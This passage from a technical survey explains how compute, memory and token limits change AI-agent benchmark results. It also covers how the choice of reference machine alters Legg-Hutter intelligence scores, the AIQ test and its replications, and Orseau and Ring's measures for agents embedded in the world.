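The gain came from two effects. When the limit rose from the recommended resources to three times as much, infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain. Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. When the limit rose from three times the recommended resources to no cap, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. The extra memory let agents use methods that were impossible before.

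One task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some AI models first install a large set of standard data-science software, and in a small container they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves, which works in both the small container and the larger one. Which approach looks better depends on the memory limit, much as the choice between r2 and r3 depends on speed.

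The effect of memory varies from test to test. On SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix problems in existing software, Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each and found that five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. A difference that small can still matter, because leading models are often only a few points apart. Anthropic advises scepticism about differences of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

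The container is only part of the agent's machine, since the language model usually runs in a data centre elsewhere. The agent uses the container to compute, so a memory limit on it restricts which policies the agent can carry out. This holds even if one counts the container as part of the environment because the agent acts on it.

### Longer time limits and larger token budgets

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied time limits on a corrected version of the same benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. Under the standard limits, more than half of all failed attempts ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with one harness to 68% with another. Buchanan and colleagues then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the original limit.

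Their clearest result comes from comparing two harnesses with the same language model, GPT-5.4. Under the standard limit, the model scored about 20 points higher with Codex than with Terminus-2. The longer limit closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Most of the apparent difference in ability was therefore a difference in speed. Speed didn't explain every failure, because most agents rarely ran out of time under the longest limits and still left some tasks unsolved.

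The Terminal-Bench team has since tried to make the limits generous enough that they no longer matter. In version 4.0, every task has an eight-hour time limit, and the team set memory and processing power using Anthropic's method, which starts by running the tasks with a large surplus of both. Frontier models now rarely run out of time. The team also treats any change to the agent's resources as a new major version of the benchmark, so everyone has to rerun their agents.

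Testers can also limit tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Like a step budget, a token budget doesn't depend on how fast the data centre is. It also has the same weakness, because a large model does far more computation per token than a small one.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. They used one harness throughout, made ten attempts at each task, and allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. The gains over typical published budgets differed greatly:

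| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

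These gains are partly due to the scoring. Agents could submit many answers, and on most of the benchmarks a single correct one counted as success, so a larger budget allowed more guesses. In half of the attempts, the agent learned whether each answer was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer in the attempts without this feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

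The budget affected some models more than others. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving as the budget grew. A test with a small budget would therefore understate the progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single number. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, similarly tests each task with time limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds.

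Such curves can cross. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 25 tasks that involved making AI software run faster or use less memory. The models worked on Nvidia H100 chips for 12 or 24 hours, depending on the task, and could keep submitting improved solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall ranking after a quarter of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead at the halfway point, and at the end it led by 91.2 to 75.2 on a 0-to-100 scale based on the models' ranks. In 135 of the 150 runs, the model improved its best result during the second half.

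A shorter contest would have had a different winner, as with the quick starter and the explorer in Legg and Hutter's example. Each model ran only once on each task, so the lead might change at a different time in another set of runs. The two leaders also used different harnesses, so the contest compared complete agents, not language models alone.

### When a larger allowance makes no difference

An agent may not use all the computing time it is given. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten AI agents each had up to 1,000 hours of graphics processor time to train language models, and people rated the results. Agents that used more time did not produce better-rated models, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.21). Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 hours, yet people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 hours each.

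That comparison is between different agents, and a good agent may need less. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same agent with the same language model. Over 312 runs, those that used more of their computing budget tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55. This doesn't show that making a run use more computing would raise its score, since an agent may keep going because its search is going well.

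Neither result conflicts with the tests that changed the limits, because these two measured how much of an allowance the agents chose to use, not how the allowance affected their scores. Raising a limit can change an agent's score only if the agent would otherwise have reached the limit or plans its work around it. In the three-rule example, a program that runs only r1 scores the same whether the known deadline is 3 seconds or 8.

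### People and AI agents with equal budgets

Time limits matter even more in comparisons between people and AI agents, because the two work at very different speeds. In 2024 the research organisation METR published RE-Bench, which compared them on AI research tasks under several time limits. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI agents of 2024 and 2025 did better than human experts on such tasks when time was short and worse when it was long.

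METR (2026) has since proposed measuring the "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more per dollar than AI agents. Counting in dollars puts wages, the cost of running the AI and the cost of experiments on one scale. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend very roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement. It estimated horizons between $0 and about $3,000. The technology news site The Decoder reported in *METR introduces a new metric* that the newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the estimates are weak evidence about later models. The horizon would also move if wages or computing prices changed, even if the people and the agents performed exactly as before.

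A newer comparison, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), held the experimental hardware fixed. It gave 24 experts and 20 AI models the same eight research problems. Each person or model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and 120 hours of clock time. The computing limit covered the experiments but not the thinking behind them, so the comparison didn't require describing a human brain and a data centre in the same units.

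A model's "compute multiplier" compares how much computing the best expert and the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier was 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Unlike the agents of 2024 and 2025, it was ahead of the experts on a budget that lasted for days.

Jaffe and Sherburn also scored the same attempts by their final results, regardless of how much computing they used. By that measure, the performance of the leading models doubled every 14.6 months between 2023 and 2026, with no sign of acceleration. The compute multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. These rates can differ this much because an attempt often improves slowly towards the end, so a model that does only slightly better overall may reach the expert's final score many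 hours sooner.

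## How the choice of reference machine changes the scores

Once a tester fixes the agent's machine, the step budget and the test length, the agent has a definite expected reward in each environment. Legg and Hutter combine these rewards into one score by weighting each environment by 2^(−K(μ)), and K(μ) depends on the reference machine. A theorem from the 1960s limits how much this choice can change K(μ), tightly enough for measuring the complexity of a long text but far too loosely for ranking agents.

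### The invariance theorem

Let K(x) be the complexity of an object x on a universal machine U, and let K′(x) be its complexity on another universal machine, U′. The invariance theorem states that K(x) and K′(x) differ by at most a constant c, which depends on the two machines but not on x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found it independently in the mid-1960s, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

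*Law without law* (2017) states as a theorem that U′ can run U's programs with the help of a fixed interpreter *q*, and the proof uses this fact. If *p* is the shortest program for x on U, then *q* followed by *p* produces x on U′, so K′(x) is at most K(x) plus the length of *q*. An interpreter that lets U run U′'s programs gives the corresponding bound on K(x), and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

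For a long object, c hardly matters. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree to within hundreds of bits. The text of *War and Peace* takes up millions of bits even when compressed, so he expected its complexity to be almost definite.

The choice of reference machine matters little for prediction, for a similar reason. If a program uses the Solomonoff prior to predict a computable sequence of bits, its number of mistakes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a different reference machine therefore adds at most a constant to this limit. In an endless sequence, a fixed number of extra mistakes is negligible.

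Short objects don't have this protection. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, observe that the constants for programming languages vary so widely that they play a major role whenever someone tries to evaluate K. Intelligence scores are especially sensitive to these constants because environments with short programs receive most of the weight.

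### Why rankings can reverse

An interpreter of c bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^c. If c is 100, at the low end of what Kolmogorov considered reasonable, the factor is more than 10^30.

A much smaller change can reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, a lever game with a complexity of 3 bits and a maze with a complexity of 8 bits. Agent A earns 0.9 in the lever game and 0.1 in the maze, while agent B earns 0.1 in the lever game and 0.9 in the maze. On the original machine, A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/256, or about 0.113, and B scores about 0.016. If a new reference machine needs 10 more bits to describe the lever game and the same 8 bits for the maze, A scores about 0.0005 and B scores about 0.0035.

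| Reference machine | Lever game | Maze | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 bits | 8 bits | 0.113 | 0.016 |
| New | 13 bits | 8 bits | 0.0005 | 0.0035 |

B now scores seven times as much as A, although neither agent's behavior has changed. In this example, A leads whenever the lever game has the shorter program, so lengthening that program by 6 bits would have been enough to put B ahead. If the new machine had added 10 bits to both programs, both scores would have shrunk by the same factor and A would still lead. But the invariance theorem allows each environment's complexity to shift by a different amount, up or down, as long as no shift exceeds c.

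Changing the reference machine can raise or lower each score by a factor of at most 2^c, so the theorem does guarantee that A stays ahead of B if A's original score was more than 2^(2c) times B's. With interpreters of only 10 bits, this guarantee requires A's score to be more than a million times B's.

### How far a reference machine can move the scores

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that one environment can determine almost the whole score. For any environment μ and any ε above 0, however small, there is a universal reference machine on which every agent π satisfies

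V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

The proof builds such a machine from an ordinary one. On the new machine, the one-bit program 1 computes μ, which gives μ a weight of 1/2. Programs from the ordinary machine run only with *n* + 1 zeros in front of them. The new machine can still run every program the ordinary machine can, so it is universal, but the weights of all the other environments add up to less than 2^(−*n*). With *n* = 10, their total is less than a thousandth.

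The coin game shows how the choice of reference machine can change a ranking. With fair coins, always guessing 1 earns twice as much as always guessing 0. Let μ be a version with the same shrinking prizes but rigged coins that never show heads. On Hibbard's machine, always guessing 0 scores at least 0.5, while always guessing 1 scores less than 0.001.

Even AIXI can lose this way. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of what AIXI would do in the first *n* cycles. It gives AIXI no reward in those cycles but gives another agent full reward. If those cycles count for most of the total reward and the reference machine gives this environment half the total weight, the other agent can outscore AIXI. AIXI has the highest possible score only if its prior uses the same reference machine as the test.

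Leike and Hutter extended these results in a version of the measure that discounts future rewards and puts every score between 0 and 1. They call an assignment of weights a "universal prior" if it gives every environment in their class a positive weight and the weights total at most 1. Shrinking all the weights in such a prior by the same factor and giving the freed weight to a single environment produces another universal prior, because every weight is still positive.

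With this method they prove that for any AIXI and any ε above 0, there is a universal prior under which that AIXI scores at most ε while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε. The extra weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to reward 0 forever ("hell") and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever ("heaven"). If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99, so the score depends almost entirely on an action the agent takes before it has observed anything.

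Their main construction, the dogmatic prior, changes AIXI's beliefs. It is built from any computable policy π, an ordinary universal prior and a threshold ε. It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. Under this prior, after any history consistent with π, π's next action is provably the only optimal one if π's expected future reward under the ordinary prior is above ε.

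With ε = 0.1, an AIXI with this prior assigns probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, to the hypothesis that deviating from π leads to hell. Even if deviating led to heaven in the other 9% of cases, its expected value would be only about 0.09, while following π is worth more than 0.1. The agent can't correct this belief while it follows π, because the two hypotheses predict the same observations until it deviates.

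Two results about intelligence scores follow:

- For any computable policy and any ε above 0, there is a universal prior under which the policy scores within ε of the highest possible score. "Do nothing" is such a policy.
- For any universal prior used in the test and any ε above 0, there is another universal prior such that an AIXI built on it scores within ε of the lowest possible score.

The do-nothing policy scores the same under the dogmatic prior as under the ordinary one. It reaches the top because the best achievable score falls to that level, since every agent that does anything else goes to hell. The second result also needs a theorem that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to any score that a policy can get. A lookup table can store the first *k* actions of even an incomputable policy, and for large enough *k*, discounting makes the later rewards as small as one likes.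 One can therefore pick a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible and give AIXI the dogmatic prior for that policy.

If the agent cares only about the first *m* cycles, some universal machine gives all policies the same score. Leike and Hutter construct it for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1. The machine treats the first *m* bits of every program as a key, and each 1 in the key swaps the agent's two actions in the corresponding cycle. All keys are equally likely, so the environment receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does. The machine is strange because none of its programs is *m* bits long or shorter, but it is universal.

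Leike and Hutter prove that, among the policies they consider, no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in one. Such an agent would score higher under any positive weights, so no choice of machine could reverse the order. Suppose a rival dominated π in this way. The two must act differently after some history, so there is an environment that replays that history and then gives reward 1 forever to an agent that acts as π does, and 0 forever to any other. This environment is computable because it stores only one finite history and one action, and π does better in it than the rival.

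Together with Hibbard's construction, this shows that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking of two policies. If policies A and B earn different expected rewards in at least one environment, then A beats B in some environment and B beats A in another. A reference machine can give half the weight to either of these environments, so some machine ranks A first and another ranks B first.

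The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine matters for prediction, but not for agents, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to AIXI's lack of exploration. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had expected AIXI to score highly on any reference machine if it could train on sample environments before the test. Training by trial and error wouldn't help a dogmatic AIXI, which would follow its policy during training too, unless the policy's expected reward became very low. An agent that is forced to explore does eventually overcome its prior, but it has to try actions that it knows are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

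### Attempts to find a natural machine

These proofs all use machines that nobody would choose in good faith. The obvious response is to allow only natural machines, but it is hard to say which machines are natural.

One proposal is to require short interpreters in both directions between a candidate machine and some standard machine. This excludes a machine with a complicated environment built into its shortest program, since the standard machine would need a long interpreter to simulate it. It doesn't clearly exclude a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter calculate that with ε = 0.001, a dogmatic machine needs at most 10 extra bits to run the programs of the ordinary machine it was built from. In the other direction, the number of extra bits grows with the complexity of the favoured policy, and "do nothing" is about as simple as a policy can be. They also note that the proposal only moves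 the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard machine.

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to do without a standard machine. An ordinary computer running a random program prints a given string of a million random bits with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A "bad" computer could be built that prints this string when its program is 0 and, when the program begins with 1, runs the rest of it on the ordinary computer. The bad computer is universal, and it prints the string with a probability of more than 1/2. It needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary computer, but the ordinary computer needs about a million to imitate it. Müller reasoned that unnatural computers are hard to imitate, so a computer's naturalness could be measured by how often other computers imitate it by chance.

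Müller defined a random walk among universal computers to find a natural weighting for averaging complexities over all of them. After a computer reads a 0 or a 1, it treats the rest of its input as some other computer would, and the walk moves to that computer. The weights would be the stable shares of time the walk spends at each computer, but Müller proved that no such shares exist. There is a sequence of computers, each very likely to lead to a slightly modified copy of itself, and the walk can drift along this sequence forever without coming back. Müller compares this behavior to a computer virus.

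The walk settles down if we restrict it to certain sets of computers, but then we have to choose the set. Suppose a set works, and we relabel the outputs of all its computers by a fixed computable rule, for example by swapping a string of a million zeros with a particular random string of the same length. The relabelled set works just as well, but in it the random string is the simple one. Müller argues that any other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will have the same ambiguity, because the mathematics doesn't determine which string stands for which object. Delahaye and Zenil take a more empirical approach, looking for models of computation whose output distributions converge. Such agreement would be reassuring, but it would still depend on which models they compare.

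A tester could pick a very small reference machine to leave little room for hidden bias, but Legg and Veness point out that even simple machines favour some environments over others. A machine that resembles the programming language Lisp favours environments with compact descriptions in terms of lists, while one that resembles Prolog favours environments with logical rules. Simple machines in general emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like the puzzles in some IQ tests. An agent that does well on these may do badly at finding its way around a building, a task that takes a long program to describe on such a machine.

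If the machine has to be complex, Legg and Veness think it should resemble the real world, so that each kind of challenge is about as likely in the test as in life. A moderate version might include three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Hibbard also takes the physical world as a guide and recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations. Short programs in such a language tend to respond to similar actions in similar ways, so an agent can learn from similarities as people do.

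Using a reference machine that imitates the real world is the most practical of the proposals for comparing agents that people will use. It gives up some of the universality that Legg and Hutter wanted, since an agent suited to a world with different physics would get a low score. Such a machine is also much harder to build, and two designers who both tried to imitate reality could produce different ones.

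Hibbard considered dropping universal machines. One physicist estimated that the universe holds no more than 10^90 bits, in which case a finite-state machine could describe it. The machine's current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. Hibbard's finite measure uses as its environments all such machines whose number of states lies between two limits. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating, and the upper limit keeps the number of environments finite, so complex ones could count for more than simple ones.

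However, this measure can fail to distinguish between agents when all machines of the same size have equal weight. Hibbard assumes that an environment never returns to an earlier state, as the second law of thermodynamics suggests is true of the universe, and that the test ends before the states run out. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, which is 0.5 if rewards are 0 or 1.

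The proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent behaves the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns there to use what it has learned. Every environment that rewards the agent's choice is therefore paired with one that doesn't. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which all optimisation methods perform equally well on average over all finite problems.

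A measure therefore needs some bias towards regular environments to distinguish agents. Hibbard's revised measure gets this bias from a numerical programming language with limits on memory and program length, and choosing the language is again choosing a reference machine. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), Hibbard still favoured finite definitions because they avoid the technical problems of infinite sets. The problem of weighting remains, however, since the environment that Leike and Hutter use to defend a policy against a rival is itself finite.

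### The AIQ test

The theorems show what the worst reference machines can do, but not how much trouble an ordinary one will cause a tester. Legg and Veness studied this using the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), a working approximation of universal intelligence. Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols that move a pointer along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. They added a symbol that writes a random value, so that environments could involve chance.

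The test draws random BF programs and uses each as an environment. Every extra bit halves the probability of drawing a program, so the sample favours short programs without anyone calculating K. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward and an observation. The test converts the reward to a scale from −100 to 100. It discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, but sets no time limit for the agent. An agent's AIQ is its average undiscounted reward over the sampled environments.

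One bit of each program determines whether the AIQ test reverses the sign of all rewards. An agent that acts at random therefore has an expected AIQ of 0. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that does nothing, because it acts the same way with either setting of the bit and loses with one what it gains with the other. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), calls a symmetric prior a natural choice. Such a prior gives the random policy a score of 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Symmetry puts random behaviour at the middle of the scale but doesn't determine how agents that learn are ranked.

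Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random chooses every action at random.
- Freq usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far and ignores observations.
- Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.
- Q(λ) also passes credit for a reward back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ) is similar but adjusts its own learning rate.
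- MC-AIXI approximates AIXI by learning a model of the environment and simulating possible futures.

The tests used a tape with 5 symbols and 10,000 sampled programs per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was slow. With 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents ranked in the expected order, as listed. In shorter tests, all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because it took longer to learn its more complex model. The order of the others stayed the same.

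The results looked much the same when Legg and Veness tried 2, 10 and 20 symbols, larger observations, a different order of reward and observation on the tape, and more computation for the environments. The larger sets of actions and observations did slow learning. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per action consistently raised its AIQ, so its score depends on its step budget as well as on the reference machine.

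The sensible order is evidence that an ordinary machine can produce a usable test, but the evidence is limited because all the variants were versions of BF. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, though they find it hopeful that BF was the first machine they tried. Many of the sampled environments were also very simple. Nearly 40% of the usable programs had 10 symbols or fewer, although some of the 30-symbol environments seemed incomprehensible to them.

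### Replications and later agents

The test gave less consistent results when Ondřej Vadinský repeated it with new samples of programs. *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) reports that on the default machine, the simpler agents' best scores were within 1.4 points of the original ones at every test length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in tests of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in tests of 100,000 cycles. The original settings for MC-AIXI are unknown, which may explain the differences. The agents' best scores ranked in the same order as in the original test.

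Changing the number of symbols, and with it the number of possible actions, changed the agents' ranking. Every agent's score except Freq's fell as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's fell most. This contradicts the original finding that the number of symbols makes no qualitative difference. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned to the 5-symbol machine, since each agent kept the same five configurations throughout. If so, retuning the agents for each machine might restore the ranking, but a ranking of fixed programs would still depend on a minor setting of the reference machine. Larger observations had no significant effect on average, though they changed MC-AIXI's place in the ranking.

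An agent's own settings can matter more than its design. Vadinský tested 840 configurations of MC-AIXI for 100,000 cycles each, and their average AIQ was 47.5. Those that planned only one cycle ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five ahead averaged 49.5. Differences between the designs were smaller than this gap, so a poor configuration could easily lower an agent's rank.

The full account of the replication, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018), concludes that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. It also warns that the environments may be too simple to separate the agents clearly.

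Later studies have applied the test to agents that learn with neural networks. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) compared ordinary Q-learning with two methods that adjust a policy directly, vanilla policy gradient and proximal policy optimisation. With enough training, all three reached similar maximum scores. With little training, their scores differed widely, because the two policy methods started lower than Q-learning and proximal policy optimisation learned faster than vanilla policy gradient. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) evaluated deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of actions.

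Vadinský and Zeman kept the 5-symbol BF machine, so their comparison can't show whether the agents would rank in the same order on a machine with different instructions. Legg and Veness had already suggested one such machine, which is used in an older intelligence test called the C-test. It has three registers in place of a tape, and could run interactive environments if instructions for input and output were added.

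## Measures in which the world itself runs the agent

Universal intelligence and the AIQ test both treat the agent as separate from its environment. The environment can send it observations and rewards, but can't slow it down, damage its memory or rewrite its code. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the duality problem, or anvil problem. Real agents run on computers that can overheat, lose power or get an upgrade. Orseau and Ring therefore developed, in three stages, a measure for agents that are part of the world and computed by it.

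### Merging universal intelligence with bounded optimality

The first stage combines Legg and Hutter's weighting of environments with bounded optimality, Russell and Subramanian's standard for the best program on a given machine. Orseau and Ring split the machine into a universal computer that runs the code, a budget of t̃ computation steps per interaction, and l̃ bits of memory for both the code and its working data. If a program exceeds either limit, the machine substitutes a default output.

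The programs can rewrite themselves. In each cycle, a program receives the latest observation and returns an action together with the program that will run in the next cycle. It receives no record of earlier cycles, so the program it returns must contain any information needed in later cycles.

AIXI would never act on such a machine because its calculations never end. The best program under the new measure does act, since it fits in l̃ bits and finishes in t̃ steps. But no algorithm can find that program in general, because the weighted average over environments is still uncomputable.

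### Code that the world can read and change

The second stage moves the program and its memory into the environment. The program only proposes its successor. The environment determines which program runs next, and may accept the proposal, corrupt it or replace it. Such an agent could predict that its programmers will install more efficient code next month. AIXI can't make that prediction, because no environment it considers can alter its code.

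The environment can write observations directly into the agent's memory and read the agent's actions from the same place, so separate channels for observations and actions are unnecessary.

An environment that reads code can also single out one program. Orseau and Ring point out that for any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other in all environments, even in the long run. Unlike the environment that Leike and Hutter used to defend a policy against a rival, this one can reward two agents differently even while they act the same. For example, if a programmer changes the penalized program by adding one instruction that does nothing, its policy stays the same, but the environment now gives it a reward of 1.

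Two programs with identical policies can thus get different scores, which is impossible in Legg and Hutter's framework. Scoring a program now requires knowing both what it does on a particular machine and how the world treats its text.

The agent in this second stage still has one unphysical advantage, because a device outside the world runs its code and returns the result immediately, however much computation that takes.

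### The world as the agent's computer

In the third stage, the environment does this computing too. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the world as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The world's machinery uses this tape as it uses any other. The value of an agent is then:

V(π_<t) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_<t) × [γ_t × u(π_1:t) + V(π_1:t)], with the sum running over every possible π_t.

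- π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, including its code, its memory and whatever the world has written there.
- π_<t is the sequence of these contents before time *t*, and π_1:t is the sequence up to and including time *t*.
- ρ, the Greek letter rho, is a probability distribution that describes how the world behaves. Here it gives the probability that the world turns the earlier contents into π_t.
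- u is a utility function that rates the sequence so far between 0 and 1.
- γ_t is the weight of time *t*. All the weights add up to 1.
- V(π_1:t) is the value still to come.

The best agent is the initial program π_1 of at most l̃ bits that has the highest V(π_1). *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2014) writes the same quantity without the recursion, as the expected sum of γ_t × u over all times.

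The formula has no separate terms for actions, observations or the machine. It no longer includes the step budget t̃, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. The memory limit l̃ now applies only to the initial program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, so Orseau and Ring keep l̃ as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the agent can grow as far as the world allows.

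A measure in which the world runs the agent can give credit for improving the hardware. In the deadline example, rule r2 earns an average of 0.25 per deadline on the original machine, and rule r3 earns an average of 0.455 on a machine twice as fast. Over ten deadlines, a program that keeps running r2 earns an average of 2.5. If another program can skip three deadlines to move itself to the faster machine and then run r3 for the remaining seven, it earns an average of about 3.2. A measure with a fixed step budget cannot represent this second plan.

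The measure can also handle uncertainty about the machine. Suppose the agent can't change its hardware, and ρ gives equal probability to the original machine and the faster one. The value of r2 is then the average of 0.25 and 0.375, or about 0.31, and that of r3 is the average of 0.21 and 0.455, or about 0.33, so r3 is the better rule. If ρ gives the original machine a probability above two thirds, r2 is better. The ranking still depends on the processor's speed, which now enters the measure through ρ.

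### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Despite these simple rules, the grid can simulate any computer.

The agent starts as a square patch of l̃ cells, and the cells around it may start in any state. The patch contains a pattern called the heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 otherwise, so the best patch is the one whose heart is expected to last longest. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. If the patch is large enough, the best design may have to detect and avoid gliders.

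A patch of nine cells, which can be filled in 2^9, or 512, ways, is small enough to work out by hand. In this example, the heart is the centre cell, which has to stay alive, and the weights are 1/2 for the first step after the start, 1/4 for the second and so on. We can compare two fillings, each in an otherwise empty grid. The "block" is a two-by-two square of live cells made up of the centre cell, the cell to its right and the two cells above them. The "row" is the centre cell and the cells to its left and right.

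Under the usual rules, both hearts last forever. Each cell of the block has three live neighbours, so nothing changes. The row turns into a column, then back into a row, and its centre cell always has two live neighbours. Now change the survival rule and leave the rule for new cells as it is:

| A live cell survives with | Score of the block | Score of the row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 live neighbours (usual rules) | 1 | 1 |
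| exactly 3 | 1 | 0 |
| exactly 2 | 0 | 1 |

No patch can score more than 1, so the block is among the best patches when survival requires exactly three neighbours and among the worst when it requires exactly two. The opposite is true of the row. The nine bits of each patch are the same in every line of the table. These bits are the program, and the rules of the grid are the machine that runs it. Changing the machine can change a program's score, as it did in the coin game, where the string 0110 scored differently under the two instruction sets. If ρ gives the "exactly 3" rule a probability of 70% and the "exactly 2" rule 30%, the block scores 0.7 and the row 0.3.

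The scores also depend on what surrounds the patch. Under the usual rules, with one live cell just outside the patch, next to the middle of its right-hand side, the block's heart survives for two steps and the row's for only one. The block therefore scores 0.75 and the row 0.5.

Larger patches raise the question of what counts as the agent. Once the patch interacts with its surroundings, the boundary between them may disappear, and the heart may drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring say that π_t can then be read as a window onto whatever part of the world the utility function rates, even the whole grid, with a utility that depends on the total number of live cells. In *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*, Flint (2021) asks a related question about power instead of survival, namely whether someone who controls only a small region at the start can steer what happens in a much larger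 one.

### What the distribution has to contain

The measure now depends on ρ, which amounts to a description of the universe, and Orseau and Ring leave it largely open. They suggest a universal distribution like Solomonoff's, biased by all the relevant knowledge people have, but admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

*Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* objects that the framework is too general if nothing constrains ρ. The post doesn't elaborate, but an extreme case illustrates the problem. If ρ describes a world that gives utility 1 forever when the initial program is 0110, and 0 when it is anything else, then 0110 is the best possible program. A similar choice of ρ can make any other program the best. Hibbard needed a specially built reference machine to produce such arbitrary results in Legg and Hutter's framework, whereas here a tester only has to choose ρ.

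A tester could rule out such cases by requiring ρ to be an honest description of the world, but that description is hard to produce. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that Orseau and Ring require a ρ that already contains our beliefs about the environment. We therefore learn little from their equation about how an agent, or anyone else, could arrive at those beliefs.

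Soares breaks the missing theory into three questions. The first is which worlds to include. Most programs that describe a world don't contain the agent being scored, and nobody has satisfactorily defined what it means for a world to contain an algorithm. The set must also include the real world, even if today's physics turns out to be wrong. The second question is how to score success when the world can alter the agent and the boundary between them can move. The third is how to weight the worlds by simplicity.

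The Heating Up game, an example from Soares, shows why the agent's hardware belongs in this description. A box holds ten prizes and lets each agent take one. An agent can get all ten by cracking the box open, but that requires a very long computation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Legg and Hutter's measure can't express this game because their environments respond only to the agent's actions, not to the heat its computation produces.

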